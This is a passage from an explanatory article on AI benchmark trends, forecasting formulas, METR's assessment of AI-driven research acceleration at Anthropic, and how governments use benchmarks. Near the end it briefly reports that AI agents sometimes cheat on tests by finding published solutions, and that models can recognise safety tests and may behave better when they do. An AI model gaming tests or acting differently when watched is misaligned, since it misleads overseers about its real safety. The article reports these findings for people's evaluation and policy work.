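Publishing a history of changes takes much less work. METR's results page links to the data and code and has a dated log, which includes the March correction. Epoch AI plans to record the exact version of the code behind each of its own benchmark runs. Without a log, readers may not notice that a figure has changed. According to TNW, Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found five altered metrics. One was Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath, which went from 87.8% to 78% and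 then to 83%. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and proposed that companies state what changed whenever they revise a figure. Readers can see from a log that two scores may not be comparable, but they can't use it to convert one into the other.

### Fresh tasks and an unchanged yardstick

Replacing old tasks with new ones reduces contamination and saturation. However, each replacement requires a new link to the old scores to keep the trend line unbroken. Anchor tasks provide that link, but the longer they stay in use, the more likely models are to have seen them or to pass them all.

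Contaminated anchors can make later models look too strong. In the earlier invented example of linking, one model scored 80% on the old test and 20% on the new one, so the new test was rated 27.7 ECI points harder. If that model had memorised some of the old answers and would otherwise have scored 70% on the old test, the true difference is only 22.3 points. Every later model that takes only the new test will then receive 5.4 points too many. At 14 points a year, that error equals more than four months of progress.

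Linking errors also build up with each replacement. If three replacements in a row each stretch the scale by 10% unnoticed, gains on the newest test will look about a third larger than they would have on the original test. Frequent revisions, like those of the Artificial Analysis index, therefore need more careful linking than a single large revision does.

A test maker can reduce the conflict by running the old and new batteries side by side before retiring the old one. The overlap has to begin while the best models still fail many of the old tasks. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 was nearly saturated soon after its release, which left little time to collect useful results from the strongest models on both that suite and its replacement.

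## How forecasters and governments use the trend lines

Forecasters extend the trend lines to estimate when AI will be able to do a particular job. Governments and AI companies use the lines to decide when to investigate a model or tighten safeguards. All of them have to add their own assumptions, which often affect the conclusion more than the measurements do.

### Turning a time horizon into a date

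The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, uses time horizons to forecast when AI could take over the programming at an AI company. The project cares about this milestone because automated programming could speed up AI research.

Such a forecast depends on how long a horizon the job requires, how quickly horizons double, and how much harder real work is than the test tasks. A simple version of the calculation is:

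months until the milestone = d × log₂(gH / h)

Here h is today's horizon, H is the required horizon and d is the doubling time in months. The factor g adjusts for the gap between tests and real work. If models can complete tasks only a tenth as long at work as in tests, g is 10.

On 8 May 2026, the longest 80% horizon on METR's chart was 3 hours 6 minutes. Some forecasts of fully automated programming require a horizon of 125 years of human work, or about 250,000 hours. That is roughly 80,000 times longer, or 16.3 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the horizon would reach that length in October 2031, with no allowance for the difference between test tasks and real work. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

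| Assumption changed | Date reached |
|---|---|
| None | October 2031 |
| Required horizon of one working year | June 2029 |
| Required horizon of one working month | April 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | March 2031 |
| Doubling time of 4.5 months | June 2032 |
| Doubling time of 7 months | November 2035 |
| Horizons 10 times shorter on real work | November 2032 |
| Horizons 33 times shorter on real work | June 2033 |
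| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | February 2029 |

Errors in estimating today's horizon affect the forecast date much less than most of these choices. ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error in human times of a factor of 2.3, which would move the date by only about five months. The required horizon matters far more, and nobody can measure it until an AI has replaced a team of programmers.

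The two rows for real work assume that the gap stays the same size. If it keeps growing, as Naam argues, the date moves by years, as it does in the row for seven months.

The last row assumes that growth speeds up, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The AI Futures Project gave weight to the possibility of accelerating growth in its original forecast. Under this assumption, all future doublings together would take 40 months. The horizon would pass any length by September 2029, so the choice of required horizon would hardly matter. METR's data cannot yet show whether growth follows such a curve.

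### Recent forecasts

In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project predicted that by late 2026 models would complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take more than a year. The project has since revised its forecasts. In April 2026, three of its members, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

Thomas Kwa of METR built a simpler, eight-parameter version of the project's model. In a February 2026 forecast listed in METR's *Notes*, he predicted that AI will have automated 99% of AI research and development by about 2032.

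Others expect automation much sooner. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that Claude leads. According to the newsletter thezvi, the extrapolation plausibly reaches near-full automation by the end of 2027. Todd's forecast depends heavily on how Anthropic defines "leads".

The assumed doubling time also has a large effect on shorter forecasts. *METR Time Horizons* compares METR's original trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months, with a more recent one, in which it doubles about every 3.5 months. Over two years, the horizon would grow 11-fold under the first trend and 116-fold under the second. *METR Time Horizons* also sketches a third case where growth slows and returns to the original rate by the end of 2026.

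None of these calculations gives a date for artificial general intelligence. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* criticised readers who took METR's original study as confirmation that AI would replace most workers within five years. It argued that the study provided little evidence about general intelligence, though it did count against the most aggressive forecasts. METR's trend has since become steeper, which weakens the case against those forecasts but doesn't make the study more informative about general intelligence.

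### How forecasts of scores have turned out

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, organised a contest in which forecasters predicted the best benchmark scores AI models would reach by 30 June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, they expected 12.7%, but the best model reached 50.3%. On MMLU, they expected 57.1%, and the best model reached 67.5%.

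The actual odds of a correct answer were seven times the forecast odds on MATH, but only about 1.6 times on MMLU. MATH was only a few months old when the contest began, so forecasters had almost no trend to extend. Another reason for the larger error is that Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematics, set the record only days before the deadline. Anyone forecasting a record has to guess whether such a model will appear in time.

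However, in the same contest, the forecasters slightly overestimated progress on a test of whether image-recognition programs can withstand deliberate tampering with the images.

In 2026, a panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected METR's 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR's reading of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May was already 91% of that forecast, with almost eight months left. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would reach about 12 hours by year's end, roughly three and a half times the forecast.

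That error is smaller than it sounds, because it amounts to reaching 3.4 hours about seven months early. The final result may also depend on which tasks count, because METR introduced a new suite in November. Forecasting questions about benchmarks need to name the version of the test, or a change of tasks could decide which forecasts were right.

### Why an accurate score forecast is not a forecast of impact

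Forecasters who can accurately predict scores understand how quickly models improve on a certain kind of test. This helps in deciding when to start work on a harder test and in estimating when a model might reach a level that calls for closer study. Predicting the effect on jobs or research also requires knowing how much of the tested ability carries over to work.

METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review code that recent AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. About half of the submissions that passed the automatic tests were not good enough for the maintainers to accept. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that a model will pass the tests on 80% of the problems. At the same acceptance rate, the model would produce usable code for only 40% of them, so a forecaster who treated every pass as usable work would overestimate the benefit by a factor of two.

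Estimates of AI's benefit are also much less certain than test scores. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers (*Featured Research*), the median respondent thought AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to doubt that the effect is that large.

The forecast in *AI 2027* can look too cautious by one measure and too bold by another. According to the newsletter thezvi, AI research at Anthropic has sped up several months ahead of the scenario's schedule, while Naam finds the scenario's task lengths far too long for real research. Both could be right, because AI can speed up research by helping people with many short tasks long before it completes long ones alone.

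### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team studied whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR was concerned that with such acceleration, extreme and risky abilities could emerge suddenly. The team published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

Anthropic gave METR's team internal benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models, and data on training compute, training methods, staffing, code and spending on AI agents. The team also saw staff surveys and forecasts for a future model, and interviewed about 15 employees on topics agreed in advance. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems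 or unreleased models.

The main measurement used the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models on this index rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the statistical interval because the result also depends on the method. According to Lorica, different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, as one would expect if Anthropic had partly been catching up with its competitors.

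Including unreleased models raised METR's estimate of the speed-up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data included three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to the newer, unreleased models. If only released models are counted, thezvi argues, a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged progress could still explain the data. Officials who can see only a public index might therefore miss an acceleration inside a company.

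METR also considered informal polls in which employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was twice the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. For example, if AI makes half of a project's work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the project takes 54% of its former time, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

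METR saw no major limits in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, because its view of these limits had changed several times as more information came in. METR also said its speed-up estimate of 1.9 could be too high, because the AECI favours tasks with checkable answers and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low if growth has recently sped up further, or if the index understates gains in real-world usefulness.

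The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### What the public cannot check

METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted the report, and whether its own findings depended on the removed information.

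Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, making the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. That trust is more reasonable because METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic's account of its own progress and takes no payment for its risk assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models. But METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to combine the redacted evidence, so other experts might have reached a different conclusion from the same data.

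### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to Anthropic's use of AI, mostly as an assistant to its researchers. It thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Training compute is only part of what a company uses. Karthik Tadepalli points out that researchers also need computing power for the experiments that test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt:

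software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is research labour by people or AI, and C is the computing power available for research. Under this formula, doubling the pace through labour alone requires about 3.5 times as much labour. If the company also doubles its research compute, it needs only twice the labour, because 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2.

In the second case, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45%. AI's share would therefore be only 55% even if it supplied all the extra labour. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share is below 50%.

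Tadepalli also argues that a company has more reason to buy research compute when AI makes its researchers more productive. If Anthropic bought compute for that reason, AI indirectly caused part of the contribution that the formula assigns to compute. The 80% and the figure below 50% may partly measure different things, the first including AI's indirect effects and the second only its direct work. The distinction matters for regulation because, if experiments need a lot of computing power, limits on research compute would slow progress even at companies with very capable AI.

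According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration, though their analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI. Spending and AI can overlap as causes, since a company may spend the additional money on running AI agents.

These objections are about why progress accelerated, and they leave METR's estimate of how much it accelerated largely intact. They matter most for forecasts in which AI keeps speeding up its own development. If much of the acceleration came from higher spending, it may fade when budgets stop growing so quickly.

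### A safety threshold defined by a slope

The size and cause of the acceleration both matter under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing the risks of its models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can meet the policy's threshold for automated research in two ways. A model could become able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic could observe or expect two years' worth of normal progress in one year.

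For the second route, Anthropic compares its pace of progress with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and it must seem likely that the trend, if it continues, will bring even greater acceleration.

Anthropic and METR have disagreed about the evidence several times in 2026. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR also thought the report's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. In August, Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to a less than twofold speed-up.

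METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

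On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the filing concerns the company's expected progress rather than a single model.

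A threshold set at twice an earlier slope is hard to apply when the true ratio is close to two. Two is well inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and 1.97 is only 1.5% below two. No reasonable analysis of the same scores could reliably show whether Anthropic was just above or just below the threshold.

The estimate of the earlier normal rate also matters. Suppose an index now rises by 26 points a year. If the normal rate was 14 points, progress is 1.86 times as fast, but if it was 12, progress is 2.17 times as fast. A two-point disagreement about the normal rate would determine whether the company had crossed its threshold. The policy also requires comparing the current pace with the fastest earlier progress, which helps prevent an unusually slow earlier period from triggering the threshold.

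The choice of scale can also change the answer. Measured in minutes of time horizon, the speed-up between o1 and GPT-5 would satisfy a rule that requires a doubling, but not in ECI points. A company therefore needs to settle on the index, its tests and the baseline before it knows the result.

A change in slope also takes time to detect. If an index that normally rises by 14 points a year starts to rise by 28, after three months the best score is only 3.5 points above the old trend, and leading models on the public ECI have a margin of error of about three points in each direction. By the time several models confirm the change, the company has already done the research that produced them.

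Allowing a decision based on expectations avoids some of this delay. In its filing, Anthropic acknowledged that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators and that it had recognised past acceleration only afterwards. But it didn't specify which future models it expects to cause the speed-up, how large the speed-up will be, or when it will happen. Outsiders with the scores can check a measured slope, but they have little way to check this forecast.

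Anthropic's policy includes plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. The company also plans to test systematically whether its models follow their intended goals, and to produce risk reports open to outside review. On 10 November it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold would require. It recommends stronger measures for the whole industry but has not committed to following them on its own.

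### How governments use benchmarks

The EU AI Act gives benchmarks a smaller role than Anthropic gives its index. The Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls in this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the developer can contest the presumption.

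The European Commission can also place a model in the category after considering criteria that include its benchmark results, size, training data, autonomy and number of users. The Act calls for appropriate technical methods but doesn't name a benchmark or set a passing score. The Commission can update the benchmarks and other indicators as the technology changes.

Comparing a model with the most advanced ones requires only a ranking, so it avoids most of the difficulties of measuring speed. It still requires tests on which the leading models score differently. The training threshold is easier to apply because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training is finished. But it becomes a worse guide to capability as training methods improve, because later models can reach the same capability with less computation.

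In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. It ran the models itself instead of relying on published scores. The best American model did better on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity.

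Such a comparison describes the gap at one date, and the next release can change that gap. CAISI has also warned that AI agents sometimes cheat on tests, for example by finding published solutions online.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses METR's time horizons to illustrate how quickly AI agents have improved. It also warns that results from pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice, a problem it calls an "evaluation gap". One reason is that some models can tell when they are being tested.

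In November, METR researchers had AI agents examine 19 tests of whether models behave as intended and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. If a model behaves better when it recognises a safety test, officials could overestimate how safe it is, even if its ability scores are accurate.

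Governments and forecasters depend on some of the same organisations. METR provides technical assistance to the European AI Office, belongs to a consortium run by the US standards institute, and works with the UK's AI Security Institute. Official conclusions that agree with METR's may therefore share its methods or data. A government that wants an independent check would need to run different tasks and time its own experts on them.
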